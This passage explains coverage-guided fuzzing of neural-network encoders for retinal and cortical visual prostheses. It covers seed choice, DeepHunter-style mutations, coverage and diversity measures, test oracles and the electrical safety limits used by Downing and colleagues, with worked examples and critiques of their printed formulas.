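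Whether a seed image is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the model's training data. Wu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Fixation-Based Retinal Prosthetic Simulation*, trained a retinal encoder on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished categories and 9,469 training images. For this encoder, an Imagenette photograph is in-distribution and a handwritten digit is OOD. The reverse is true for an encoder trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Describing ImageNet simply as "OOD data" would therefore be correct for the MNIST encoder but wrong for the Imagenette one.

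How testers prepare the images also matters. Wu and colleagues divided each photograph into 256 patches and gave their encoder only the 25 that a vision network rated most important. Whole photographs shrunk to the size of a patch would be unlike the encoder's training inputs, even if every photograph came from the training set.

Photographs would still be useful seeds for this encoder, because Wu and colleagues trained it for correct classification, not for safe currents. Photographs would test how it behaves in ordinary use. The tester would need other sources for unfamiliar images, perhaps infrared pictures or footage from a camera with a dirty lens.

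### What each source of seeds can reveal

Training images are the easiest seeds to obtain, and their results are the easiest to interpret. The developer knows the model handles these images reasonably well, so if a slightly rotated copy causes a violation, the rotation is the likely cause. Held-out images from the same population are a little better, but with either kind of seed, the fuzzer stays close to the kind of picture the developer has already checked.

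Seed images can come from a population related to the training data, such as handwritten letters for a digit encoder or X-rays from a second hospital for a classifier. For a visual prosthesis that already has some photographs in its training data, the best example would be video from sighted volunteers who wear the device's camera at home and outdoors. Failures on such images are easy to justify as relevant, but the images are expensive to collect and any collection has gaps. Volunteers may never walk into a dark cellar or look straight at a low sun, and a fuzzer that starts from their footage will test those conditions only if a mutation happens to produce a similar image.

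Photographs from an unrelated dataset cost almost nothing and are varied. Their large bright areas can show whether the encoder drives too many electrodes at once. However, people who put photographs on the web have usually framed them, focused them and thrown away the bad ones. A camera on a moving head produces blurred, tilted and badly exposed pictures, often with no clear subject. Blurring and dimming ImageNet seeds makes them somewhat more like these pictures.

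Random noise seems at first to be the most thorough source, since it favours no kind of picture. In fact it covers a narrow range. Suppose each of the 2,401 pixels in a 49 × 49 image takes an independent random value between 0 and 1. The average pixel is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the mean brightness of a whole image has a standard deviation of

0.29 / √2,401 ≈ 0.006

Practically every such image has a mean brightness between 0.48 and 0.52. None will be dark or bright, or contain a wall or a sky. A tester could run millions of them and learn mainly how the encoder responds to uniform grey static.

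Random noise images can still trigger violations. Downing and colleagues included a strategy that used only random images, with no seeds or mutation. They gave each strategy a combined score for the number and diversity of violations it found, and repeated the scoring with each safety limit lowered by 10% in turn. On the retinal encoders, random images scored about 0.5, while the best guided strategy scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Random images scored higher than the other unguided strategies, including those that mutated real seeds. On the cortical encoders, an unguided strategy that used seeds scored higher than random images. Noise is therefore worth including as an easy comparison, although a violation on noise alone is weak evidence of what will happen to a user.

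Software can generate images to a tester's specifications. A text-to-image model can produce a wet staircase at night, or keep the main object in a seed image and replace the background. This lets the tester fill particular gaps in a collection and change one thing at a time. The images reflect the biases and gaps in the generator's own training data, and they may contain fine artefacts that no camera would produce but that a network might respond to. When the model under test is a classifier, someone also has to check that each generated picture still matches its label. Scenes rendered with ordinary 3D graphics look less natural but give exact control over lighting and distance.

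When the target is known, it helps to choose seeds that are already close to it. A tester worried about total current should start with images of snow, white walls and bright windows rather than wait for the fuzzer to brighten a dark photograph. This deliberately biases the seed set, which does no harm when the aim is to find a counterexample.

### The six seed sets in the prosthesis study

Downing and colleagues tested each coverage strategy six times, using a different seed set each time. They drew three sets from the training data of the encoder under test and three from ImageNet, so the tests started from both familiar and unfamiliar images. Using several sets also makes the average less dependent on one unusually favorable image. However, the familiar sets can differ between encoders trained on different data.

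The article does not state how many images each seed set contains. The results section describes "seed sets drawn from" each source, which suggests several images per set. The methods section describes three images from the training distribution and three from ImageNet, which could mean that each set is a single image. Two details favour the first reading. The researchers made ten mutants from each selected seed so that descendants of one seed would not swamp the seed set early in the run, a precaution that makes little sense if the set started with only one seed. They also adapted their mutations and selection rule from *DeepHunter*, where a seed is a single image and the fuzzer works through many. The number matters because three individual photographs would be a small sample of ImageNet, and Herrera and colleagues warn against single seeds even for ordinary software.

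The article also does not describe how the researchers sampled the photographs, turned them grey or scaled their brightness. It refers readers to a public code repository for model sizes, hyperparameters (settings that the researchers choose before a run) and numbers of tests. The way a photograph is prepared can decide whether it passes. In the earlier illustration, current is proportional to mean brightness and an average photograph draws 6.9 mA. The retinal encoder takes a square image, but most photographs are not square. If the tester crops a 4:3 photograph to a square, its mean brightness stays at about 0.45 and the current exceeds the 6 mA limit. If the tester instead keeps the full width and fills the rest of the square with black bars, a quarter of the image is black, so the mean falls to 0.34, the current falls to 5.2 mA and the photograph passes.

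The method of converting images to grey has a smaller effect on average, but a noticeable one on some scenes. A common formula weights red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114. For a blue sky with red, green and blue values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, this formula gives 0.40, while a plain average gives 0.50. A picture that is mostly sky is therefore about a quarter brighter when converted with the plain average.

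The published results are averages over the six seed sets and three simulated patients, so they do not show whether ImageNet seeds led to more violations than training images, or to different ones. Downing and colleagues conclude that the retinal encoders can produce unsafe pulses when exposed to OOD inputs. This may well be right, since a heavily mutated digit can be OOD too, but it does not establish that photographs were responsible for the unsafe pulses. The comparison with conventional testing does not separate the causes either, because that testing used only each model's own test images, unaltered, while fuzzing used different images and also mutated them.

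Even with a breakdown by source, more seed sets would be needed to show the difference convincingly for a single encoder. With three sets of each kind, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. If all three ImageNet sets beat all three training sets on one encoder, a simple rank test would give a two-sided *p*-value of 2/20, or 0.1, and a larger gap would not lower it.

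A tester can also run every seed unaltered and record the violations before starting the fuzzer. This takes little extra work and would help to separate the effect of the seeds from the effect of the mutations. In the published pseudocode, the list of violations starts empty and grows only when the program tests a mutant. An ImageNet photograph that broke a limit before anyone altered it would therefore not appear in the list, although that would be more worrying than a violation by a mutant.

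### Is any different dataset a meaningful test?

*Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2020) criticises the habit of training a model on one dataset and treating any other dataset as a test of unfamiliar input. The paper is about out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, in which software tries to recognise that an input is foreign. Researchers often trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects, and tested whether the detector could pick out noise, house numbers or pictures of scenes. Simple pixel statistics are enough to tell these apart from CIFAR-10, and the paper shows that very trivial methods do reasonably well. Tiny ImageNet is a harder test, but it contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, as CIFAR-10 does. A detector that flags those pictures may only be recognising how the dataset was collected and processed.

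They propose instead to define meaningful changes by the model's task. If the task is to recognise objects, the model should flag a new kind of object but still work when the camera or compression method changes. They recommend leaving one category out of training and testing whether the detector flags it, which keeps the source of the images nearly constant. They also propose finer versions, such as leaving out one of six spider species. One of their examples is medical diagnosis, where a tool should flag a disease it was not trained on instead of assigning it to a known one.

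This objection is hard to answer for the X-ray classifier. A detector that rejects street photographs may still accept an X-ray that shows an unfamiliar disease, which is the error that can harm a patient.

Ahmed and Courville's objection has less force against a test of whether an encoder breaks a current limit. They want models to be robust to changes that do not matter for the task, and no change of camera, brightness or subject makes an excessive current acceptable. An encoder that exceeds the limit merely because photographs contain more grey than digits lacks this robustness. The test can also meet their demand for a specified context, since the camera is worn on a person's head and photographs are more relevant to that use than digits. They concede that tests with foreign datasets may have some value as a very preliminary check of reliability, and searching for violations in a simulated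 encoder is such a check.

The objection still limits what a tester can conclude. An encoder that passes on ImageNet has passed only on well-framed web photographs, which don't represent OOD images in general. If it fails, matched seeds can help identify which feature of the photographs is responsible. Inverting a digit to black on white keeps the content but raises the mean brightness from 0.13 to 0.87. Reducing a street photograph to white outlines on black keeps the scene but makes its pixel values resemble a digit's. If the inverted digits break the limit and the outlined streets do not, brightness is the likely cause, and adding more kinds of objects to the training data would probably not fix the failure.

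## Mutating the seeds and steering the search

After a tester chooses the seed images, the fuzzer alters them and selects which altered images to alter again. Downing and colleagues based both steps on *DeepHunter* but added their own ways of measuring coverage.

### One round of the search

Before the search starts, the program calculates how much coverage the seeds already achieve. Some coverage measures depend on the usual range of each output, so the program may also run a separate collection of images through the encoder to record those ranges. A round then goes like this:

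1. The fuzzer picks one image from the seed set.
2. It copies the image and applies one transformation, chosen at random.
3. It runs the encoder on this mutant and reads off the pulse settings for every electrode.
4. If the mutant raises the coverage score, the fuzzer adds it to the seed set.
5. If the pulse settings break any limit, the fuzzer adds the mutant to the list of violations.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has made ten mutants of the same image, and then picks again.

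The search ends after a fixed number of tests. The checks in steps 4 and 5 are independent, so the fuzzer may keep a harmless mutant because it produced new behaviour. It may also record a dangerous mutant and then drop it because it produced nothing new.

Each of the ten mutants differs from the chosen image by a single change. Larger changes build up only when the fuzzer keeps a mutant and mutates it again, so the rule for keeping mutants also controls how far the search can move from its seeds.

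DeepHunter sets an image aside once the classifier gets it wrong, but Downing and colleagues keep a violating mutant in the seed set if it raised coverage. Keeping the mutant makes sense for safety limits because a violation can get worse. A mutant that exceeds the current limit by 5% may be one change away from one that exceeds it by 40%.

### The transformations and their limits

The fuzzer can apply affine transformations, which move pixels by shifting, rotating, scaling or shearing (slanting) the image. It can also change the brightness or contrast, blur the image, add noise or alter individual pixels. All of these mutations except altering individual pixels come from DeepHunter.

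DeepHunter limits the transformations because it tests classifiers and has no person to label its mutants. It treats a mutated 7 as still a 7 and counts any other answer as an error. If the mutation goes too far, this can count a correct answer as an error. For instance, a classifier would be right to call an upside-down 6 a 9.

To keep the meaning of an image, DeepHunter allows only one affine transformation in its whole line of descent. If an image already has a rotated ancestor, the fuzzer can change its pixel values but cannot shift or scale it. Changes to pixel values can accumulate, subject to a limit on the total. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the limit is

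largest change to any pixel ≤ 255, if fewer than *α* × (number of pixels) have changed

largest change to any pixel < *β* × 255, otherwise

where *α* and *β* are fractions that the tester chooses. A few pixels may therefore change completely, as they would with specks of dust, but a change to the whole image must be mild. The program compares each mutant with the original seed, or with the version just after the affine transformation if there was one. It does not compare the mutant with its immediate parent, because a long series of small changes could then add up to a large one.

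Huawei's published code for reproducing DeepHunter sets *α* to 2% and *β* to 20%. With these values, up to 48 pixels in a 49 × 49 image could change by any amount. If more pixels changed, each would have to change by less than 51 levels. Adding 40 levels to every pixel would pass, but adding another 40 in a later round would fail because the total change from the original would be 80. However, Huawei's code appears to swap the two branches. It accepts any difference when many pixels have changed and applies the 20% limit only when few have, so a tester who reused it could get images that DeepHunter would reject.

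DeepHunter also makes more mutants from images that have more room left to change. It estimates this room by subtracting the change already made from the largest total change allowed. In the example, an image that is 40 levels brighter everywhere has used nearly four fifths of the allowed change, so it would get fewer new mutants than a fresh seed. Downing and colleagues make ten mutants each time, whatever the image.

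According to the conference version of *DeepHunter*, up to 98% of its mutants kept the meaning of the seed. Downing and colleagues call their own procedure similar but do not say whether they kept the mutation limits, and their pseudocode does not check for them. Whether they did affects the comparison between digits and photographs. In the earlier illustration, a typical digit's mean brightness would have to rise from 0.13 to 0.39 to reach the 6 mA limit. If no pixel may gain more than 20% of the scale, brightening can raise the mean to 0.33 at most, or about 5.1 mA. The digit could then exceed 6 mA only if an affine transformation also changed it, for example by enlarging the stroke. Without the mutation limits, brightening alone would be enough.

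A stimulus encoder's safety limits apply whatever the picture shows, so the remaining reason to limit mutations is to stay close to images that a camera could produce. A cap on pixel changes does this crudely. Vekariya and colleagues dropped such caps from their fuzzer because fog, rain and motion blur occur on real roads and substantially change most of an image. Motion blur is just as common with a head-mounted camera.

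### Choosing the next image to mutate

DeepHunter applies its preference for less-used seeds to batches of images, and Vekariya and colleagues restate the rule for single images:

*P*(*s*) = 1 − *g*(*s*)/*γ*, if *g*(*s*) < (1 − *p*<sub>min</sub>) × *γ*

*P*(*s*) = *p*<sub>min</sub>, otherwise

Here *g*(*s*) is the number of times the fuzzer has already picked image *s*, *γ* controls how quickly the probability falls, and *p*<sub>min</sub> is a floor that ensures every image can still be picked. The values of *P*(*s*) do not add up to 1 across the seed set, so a program can either divide them by their sum or draw an image at random and accept it with probability *P*(*s*).

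The version that Downing and colleagues print has a different condition. It applies the falling formula when *g*(*s*) > 1 − *p*<sub>min</sub>*γ*, so the inequality points the other way and the brackets are missing. With *γ* = 20 and *p*<sub>min</sub> = 0.1, values chosen only for illustration, the two versions compare as follows:

| Times already picked | DeepHunter's rule | Rule as printed by Downing and colleagues |
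|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.1 | −0.25 |

The printed condition here amounts to *g*(*s*) > −1, which is always true, so the floor never applies and the probability eventually becomes negative. With a small *γ* such as 5, a new image would get the floor value of 0.1 and an image picked once would get 0.8, which reverses the intended preference for new images.

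The preprint by Downing and colleagues contains the same condition. The condition may be a copying error that is not in their program, but a negative probability would not necessarily crash a program. If the program picks an image whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below *P*(*s*), it would never again pick an image whose *P*(*s*) is negative.

The article's text is also inconsistent with its formula. In the list of steps, images are weighted by how often they have "previously led to new violations", but the definition under the formula makes *g*(*s*) a count of earlier selections. Weighting by violations would return the search to images that had already caused failures, while weighting by selections would spread it across the seed set. The count of selections is the more likely reading because DeepHunter's original rule uses it.

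The exact rule for choosing images may not matter much. In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xie, Chen and colleagues ran DeepHunter on LeNet-4, a small digit classifier, for 2,000 iterations from 500 seeds. They found 2,096 errors with the rule that favours less-used images and 2,030 when every image was equally likely to be chosen. They report a single total for each rule, so the 3% gap could easily be chance. They found only about 680 errors with each of two rules that favour the newest mutants. An error in the floor would matter most in a long run from very few seeds, where many images reach it.

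### Coverage relative to the safety limits

Downing and colleagues call one of their two main measures Violation-Output K-Multisection Violation Proportion, or VO-KMVP. For each limit, the program divides the quantity that the encoder produced by the highest permitted value. A total current of 4.5 mA against a limit of 6 mA gives a ratio of 0.75, and any ratio above 1 is a violation. The program divides the range of ratios into *K* equal bins and marks a bin as covered when any test produces a ratio inside it. In symbols, a test with output *y* covers bin *k* (counting from 0) if

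min + *k*(max − min)/*K* ≤ *α*(*y*)/*c* < min + (*k* + 1)(max − min)/*K*

where *α*(*y*) is the quantity, *c* is its limit, and min and max are the ends of the range. Ratios outside the range go into the nearest end bin. Coverage is the share of all bins that the tests have covered:

coverage = (number of covered bins) / (*K* × *A* + *K* × *E* × *N*)

*A* is the number of limits on the whole device, such as total current. *E* is the number of limits on each electrode, such as charge, and *N* is the number of electrodes. The retinal implant has 225 electrodes, two limits per electrode and two for the whole device, so the program tracks 452 ratios. Each ratio has ten bins, for a total of 4,520.

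A small example shows how the measure steers the search. Take two electrodes, one limit per electrode and four bins from 0 to 2, which makes eight bins in all. The bins run from 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1, 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2. The seed produces ratios of 0.3 and 0.7, so it covers two of the eight bins. The fuzzer then tries five mutants in turn:

| Image | Ratio at electrode 1 | Ratio at electrode 2 | Bins covered so far | Kept for mutation? | Violation? |
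|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2 of 8 | Already in the set | No |
| Mutant A | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3 of 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Mutant B | 0.45 | 1.4 | 3 of 8 | No | Yes |
| Mutant C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5 of 8 | Yes | No |
| Mutant D | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6 of 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Mutant E | 0.1 | 3.5 | 6 of 8 | No | Yes |

Mutant A covers one new bin, because its 1.2 falls in an empty bin while its 0.4 falls in the same bin as the seed's 0.3. The fuzzer keeps A for further mutation and records it as a violation. It also records mutant B as a violation but does not mutate it further, because B is much like A.

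VO-KMVP rewards low ratios as much as high ones until their bins are full, so Downing and colleagues' description of it as rewarding tests that move closer to the safety limit is only partly right. Mutant C raised coverage more than any other mutant by lowering the ratio at electrode 2 and raising the ratio at electrode 1 to a value still within the limit. Ordinary images soon fill the low bins and leave mainly the high ones empty, and VO-KMVP then pushes the search towards dangerous outputs.

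Mutant E, at 3.5 times the limit, is by far the worst stimulus in the table. But because it is beyond the top of the range, it shares the top bin with mutant D, so the fuzzer does not explore further from it. A tester who cares about extreme outputs needs a higher maximum or wider bins at the top.

Some bins may be impossible to reach. The cortical encoders can't deliver more than 21.76 nC per electrode, and the limit is 20.4 nC, so their highest possible charge ratio is about 1.07. Of the four bins above, the one from 1.5 to 2 would stay empty however long the fuzzer ran. A coverage score of 0.75 could therefore mean that the tests had reached every reachable charge bin.

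Two variants of the measure count different bins. VO-KMVP-V counts only bins above the limit, so it would keep mutants A and D but not C. VO-VCC has two bins per ratio, one for safe values and one for violations, and would keep only A.

### Coverage of each output's range

The other main measure, Violation-Output K-Multisection Output Coverage or VO-KMOC, ignores the limits. It divides the range of each encoder output into *K* bins, using the lowest value (lo) and highest value (hi) that the encoder produced on the separate collection of images. A test covers bin *k* of an output if its value *v* satisfies

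lo + *k*(hi − lo)/*K* ≤ *v* < lo + (*k* + 1)(hi − lo)/*K*

and coverage is again the share of bins covered:

coverage = (number of covered bins) / (*K* × number of outputs)

The retinal encoder has 675 outputs, three per electrode. If an electrode's amplitude ranged from 0 to 80 µA, dividing that range into *K* = 4 bins would make each bin 20 µA wide.

The two measures can disagree about whether a stimulus is new. A pulse of 100 µA lasting 0.2 ms and a pulse of 50 µA lasting 0.4 ms both deliver 20 nC, so they have the same charge ratio, but in VO-KMOC they can fall into different bins for both amplitude and duration. For the cortical encoders this difference nearly disappears, because frequency and duration are fixed and the charge on an electrode is proportional to its amplitude. VO-KMVP then differs from VO-KMOC mainly in its bin edges and its extra bins for total current and number of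 active electrodes.

The printed formula for VO-KMOC does not assign outlying values to any bin. In the example, an amplitude of 300 µA would not cover any bin, even though an unfamiliar image might cause such an output. The fuzzer would still record a violation if the pulse broke a limit, and it would keep the mutant if any of the other outputs reached an empty bin. The article explicitly puts outlying values in the end bins for VO-KMVP, so the program may do the same for VO-KMOC. The measure also depends on which images are used to record the ranges, since ranges recorded on digits may be much narrower than those recorded on photographs.

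Both measures need a sensible number of bins. With too few, the fuzzer soon stops finding new ones and keeps mutating the original seeds, while with too many, it keeps nearly every mutant because almost all of them land in a new bin. DeepHunter groups values into bins because no two images produce exactly the same numbers, so every mutant would otherwise look new.

Downing and colleagues chose *K* for their own measures with short trial runs, judging each setting by the number and type of violations found. For the older measures based on a network's internal units, they took the settings from earlier research on other networks, so the comparison probably favours the new measures somewhat.

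They also tried measuring coverage of the input images. One measure, I-KMIC, divides the brightness range of every pixel into bins, but random noise can fill the bins quickly. With ten bins per pixel, each noise image has a one in ten chance of hitting any given bin, so 44 noise images would cover about 99% of them. As the previous section showed, those images would all have nearly the same mean brightness. Another measure, I-Div-approx, divides the features that a separate network extracts from the image, which is closer to measuring what the picture looks like.

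### Neuron coverage

Much earlier work measured coverage inside the network. The units that add up weighted inputs are also called neurons, and in ordinary neuron coverage a neuron counts as covered once its output reaches a threshold *t* on at least one test:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons that reached *t*) / (number of neurons)

The idea comes from ordinary software, where testers count how many lines of code their tests have run. A line that never ran could hide a bug, and by analogy so could a neuron that was never active. Researchers later proposed finer versions:

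| Measure | What the tests must do to raise it |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (NC) | Push a neuron above a fixed threshold |
| K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) | Reach a new section of the neuron's range on the training data |
| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | Push a neuron above or below that range |
| Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) | Push a neuron above that range |
| Top-K neuron coverage (TKNC) | Make a neuron one of the K most active in its layer |

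There is some evidence that this kind of guidance helps find more errors. In the LeNet-4 experiment, Xie and colleagues found 2,096 errors with ordinary neuron coverage, between 1,124 and 2,032 with each of the other four measures, and 390 with random testing. The guided searches worked better, but not necessarily because neuron coverage is a good way to choose mutants. A guided fuzzer also builds on the mutants it keeps, so its images can change more. A fairer control would keep the same number of mutants at random. Downing and colleagues included a strategy that keeps every mutant, and on the cortical encoders it scored well above ordinary neuron coverage.

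The ranking of the measures also depends on the network. *DeepHunter* reports larger experiments in which each search ran for 24 hours. On LeNet-4, searches guided by ordinary neuron coverage found the most errors, about 4,700. Across seven networks, however, they found the fewest, about 19,500, compared with 54,200 for a measure that tracks the least active neurons. Neuron coverage led to no errors on ResNet-20, a network for small colour photographs. The search stopped activating new neurons after 24 batches, and from then on every mutant was one mild change away from an image already in the set, which was not enough to cause an error.

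For a stimulus encoder, the threshold can hide large changes in output. If *t* is 0.5 and a neuron outputs 0.6 on one test, the neuron counts as covered. If a later image drives it to 6, the score does not change, even if the current on an electrode rises tenfold. The score can also rise because a neuron becomes active for the first time, even if the pulses do not noticeably change. SNAC would register the jump to 6 if it exceeded the training range, but not a further jump to 60.

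Downing and colleagues cite four analyses, published between 2019 and 2024, as evidence that neuron coverage is a poor indicator of a network's outputs or its robustness in real use. In more recent work, Guo and colleagues describe the link between higher coverage and more errors as an assumption of the field, and they list the relation between neuron-based coverage and the goals of testing among the field's unsolved problems.

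In a newer experiment, Vekariya and colleagues compared three neuron-based measures with four that use only a late layer of the network. One of the four, latent space class dispersion, measures how far an image's features lie from the average for its category. A search guided by this measure took about 128 minutes on average. Ordinary neuron coverage took 8.7 times as long, and KMNC took more than two days. Retraining on the failures made the classifiers more robust by similar amounts, whichever measure had guided the search.

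These results are a good argument against spending computation on neuron coverage, but they do not show that the measures that need less computation guide the search well. All 84 fuzzing set-ups used some form of coverage guidance, so the similar gains might come mostly from the mutations. Class dispersion also requires categories, which an encoder doesn't have, but a tester could instead measure the distance from the average of all training images.

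Calculation time also affects the comparison in the prosthesis study. Downing and colleagues gave every strategy the same running time, so a measure that takes longer to calculate gets fewer tests. This is fair for a developer with a fixed amount of testing time, but a poor result for neuron coverage may reflect slow calculation as much as bad guidance. Neuron coverage also requires access to the network's internal values, which an outside tester may not have. VO-KMVP and VO-KMOC need only the encoder's inputs and outputs.

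### Counting different failures

A fuzzer can produce a huge number of violations that show a developer only one fault. Once it has found an image that leads to an impossible pulse, it can change one pixel at a time and collect thousands of images that lead to almost the same pulse. Downing and colleagues included a strategy, B-Local, that works roughly this way, making small changes to the seed with the most violations. It found by far the most violations and had the lowest diversity.

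They therefore calculated two measures of diversity after each run. One is geometric diversity, which *Fuzzing the brain* takes from work by Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2023) on classifiers. A network called VGG16 turns each violating image into a list of numbers that describe its visual features. The program stacks these lists as the rows of a matrix *A* and calculates

geometric diversity = det(*A A*<sup>T</sup>)

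With two images, this determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that their feature vectors span. If both vectors have length 1 and the angle between them is *θ*, it equals sin²*θ*. Two copies of one image score 0, two similar images with vectors 10° apart score 0.03, and two unrelated images with vectors at a right angle score 1. With more images, the determinant is a squared volume in higher dimensions.

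The determinant is very sensitive to duplicates. If two images in a set of 200 have identical features, it is zero however varied the other 198 are. The determinant also depends on the number of images, so the researchers averaged it over five random samples of 200 violations from each run. This stops a strategy from getting a higher diversity score merely by finding more violations.

Geometric diversity describes how varied the images look, but not how varied the failures are. A photograph of a beach and one of a hospital corridor may have very different features and still overload the same electrode by the same amount. The second measure, violation-space diversity, addresses this by comparing the outputs. For each electrode it uses the amplitude and two degrees of violation, one for charge and one for pulse timing:

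degree = max(0, ratio to the limit − 1)

A charge 20% above the limit has a degree of 0.2, and any charge within the limit has a degree of 0. The program calculates the standard deviation *σ* of each value across the violating tests and combines them:

violation-space diversity = √(*σ*<sub>1</sub>² + *σ*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *σ*<sub>*J*</sub>²)

For the retinal implant, *J* is 675. The article's formula leaves out the square inside the standard deviation. Deviations from an average always add up to zero, so the formula as printed would give zero for every set of tests. The researchers report differing scores, so their program presumably includes the square.

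Suppose diversity is calculated for two electrodes, using only the degree of charge violation at each. If one test gives 0.2 and 0, and a near-duplicate gives 0.21 and 0, the diversity is 0.005. If the second test instead gives 0 and 0.2, so that the violation moves to the other electrode, the diversity is 0.14. Adding a thousand near-duplicates to the first pair would raise the count but leave the diversity close to zero.

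The diversity score combines differences in which electrodes are overloaded with differences in severity, so a high score does not always mean that violations are spread across the implant. Two tests that overload the same electrode by 10% and by 110% have a diversity of 0.5, more than the pair that overloaded different electrodes by 20%. A developer who wants to know which electrodes are at risk has to check each one.

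Violation-space diversity is also closely connected to the measures that steer the search. It uses the same charge and timing ratios that VO-KMVP divides into bins, and the same amplitudes that VO-KMOC divides into bins. A search that keeps mutants because these values are new should produce a wide spread of values. Geometric diversity is a more independent check, since neither of the two main coverage measures uses the features of the image.

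## Deciding which outputs count as failures

A fuzzer can record a failure only if the tester has given it a rule for recognising one. When a model predicts a quantity, testers usually count an output as a failure if it differs from the correct value by more than a set tolerance. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to a network that predicts steering angles from road images. It repeated the count for tolerances from 0° to 25° and averaged the results.

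A stimulus encoder has no single correct output for an image, since several quite different pulse patterns might work equally well. The tester therefore needs a test oracle that doesn't depend on knowing the correct output. It can be a physical limit on the output, a required relation between the outputs for related inputs, or a requirement that the encoder reject the input.

### Limits, relations and rejections

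A physical limit is the easiest oracle to apply, because the program can check each output against it without using the image. But it catches only the kinds of harm that someone specified in advance.

A relation can catch some of the failures that a limit misses. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. For an encoder, one reasonable relation is that a barely visible change to the image should not change the pulses much. If no pixel changes by more than 1% of the brightness scale, the tester might require

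|*a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*′) − *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)| ≤ *δ* for every electrode *i*

where *x* is the original image, *x*′ is the altered one, *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the current on electrode *i*, and *δ* is a tolerance that the tester chooses. Suppose *δ* is 10 µA and some faint noise raises one electrode from 40 to 95 µA. Both stimuli may be well within the safety limits, but the pair fails. The user would probably see that spot flicker, since camera noise changes with every frame.

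The relation has to hold for a good encoder, and it is easy to choose one that doesn't. For example, moving the picture sideways by one electrode should not simply move the pulse pattern by one electrode, because the nerve fibres under each electrode in the retina run differently and a good encoder compensates for them. A test that expected this shift would report failures in an encoder that was working properly. An encoder that outputs zero for every image trivially satisfies any relation that requires its pulses to stay the same. To catch such an encoder, the tester can also require that two clearly different scenes not produce nearly identical pulses. This requirement also catches an encoder that drives every electrode to its maximum.

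Testers can also start from a written requirement. *RBT4DNN* (2025) describes a method that uses image generators to produce inputs matching a stated requirement, which can include how outputs should relate to inputs. The researchers had no precise way to check whether a generated image matched its requirement, so they inspected random samples themselves.

Another option is to run two models on the same image and compare their outputs. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) describes DeepXplore, which searches for inputs on which several networks trained on the same data disagree, and notes that TensorFuzz can compare a network with its quantised version, which stores each weight less precisely. The second comparison would suit implants, because a developer may well have to quantise an encoder to run it on a small battery-powered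 processor. The original and quantised encoders should produce almost the same pulses, whereas two separately trained encoders can produce different pulses that result in similar percepts.

The requirement to reject comes from ordinary software, which often checks its input before doing anything else. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a square-root function that should raise an error when it receives a negative number. Dola and colleagues write such a specification as

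*S*: ℝ<sup>*n*</sup> → ℝ<sup>*m*</sup> ∪ {*e*}

For an encoder, *n* would be the number of pixels, *m* the number of pulse settings, and *e* an error message returned instead of pulses. Most networks have no *e* and accept any image of the right size.

Developers can add a separate detector that warns when an image is unlike the training data. A common design is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. After training on the same data as the main model, it rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so a large rebuilding error is a reason to reject the image. In a detector called SelfOracle, the developer sets the threshold by choosing what share of familiar images it may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%. At 20 frames a second, that would be about 7 frames an hour, while a rate of 1% would reject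 720 frames, or 36 seconds of every hour.

Those rates apply only to images like the training data. A detector trained on digits would probably reject nearly every frame of a walk down the street, and an implant that discarded the rejected frames would leave its user blind outdoors. A tester who required the encoder to reject everything unfamiliar would record this as a success. That requirement suits a chest X-ray classifier far better than a visual implant, where it makes sense for little besides a covered lens or a corrupted frame.

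### The four safety limits

Downing and colleagues use physical limits. Each pulse in their tests is biphasic, which means that current flows first in one direction and then in the other, so that the second phase removes the charge that the first one delivered. For electrode *i*, the encoder sets the frequency *f*<sub>*i*</sub> in hertz, the duration *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of each phase in milliseconds and the amplitude *a*<sub>*i*</sub> in microamps. The program calculates four quantities and records a violation if any of them is above zero:

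Pulse timing: 2*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − 1000/*f*<sub>*i*</sub>

Charge: *p*<sub>*i*</sub>*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *ε*<sub>1</sub>

Total current: Σ*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *ε*<sub>2</sub>

Active electrodes: (number of electrodes with *a*<sub>*i*</sub> > 0) − *ε*<sub>3</sub>

The program applies the timing and charge formulas to every electrode and the other two to the whole device.

| Limit | Retinal encoders | Cortical encoders |
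|---|---|---|
| Both phases must fit into one cycle | Depends on the frequency | Always met, because timing is fixed |
| Charge per phase on one electrode (*ε*<sub>1</sub>) | 0.628 µC | 0.0204 µC (20.4 nC) |
| Total current (*ε*<sub>2</sub>) | 6 mA | 3.6 mA |
| Active electrodes (*ε*<sub>3</sub>) | 100 of 225 | 30 of 60 |

If a retinal electrode delivers 400 µA for 2 ms, the charge is 0.8 µC, which is above the limit of 0.628 µC. For a 2 ms phase, the limit allows at most 314 µA.

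Those 2 ms phases also make the complete pulse 4 ms long, but at 300 Hz a new pulse is due every 1000/300 = 3.33 ms. No stimulator can deliver this at any current. The longest phase that fits at 300 Hz is 1.67 ms.

A stimulus can also exceed the total-current limit without overloading any single electrode. If 100 retinal electrodes each carry 70 µA, the total is 7 mA, which is above the 6 mA limit. With 2 ms phases, each electrode delivers only 0.14 µC, less than a quarter of the charge limit.

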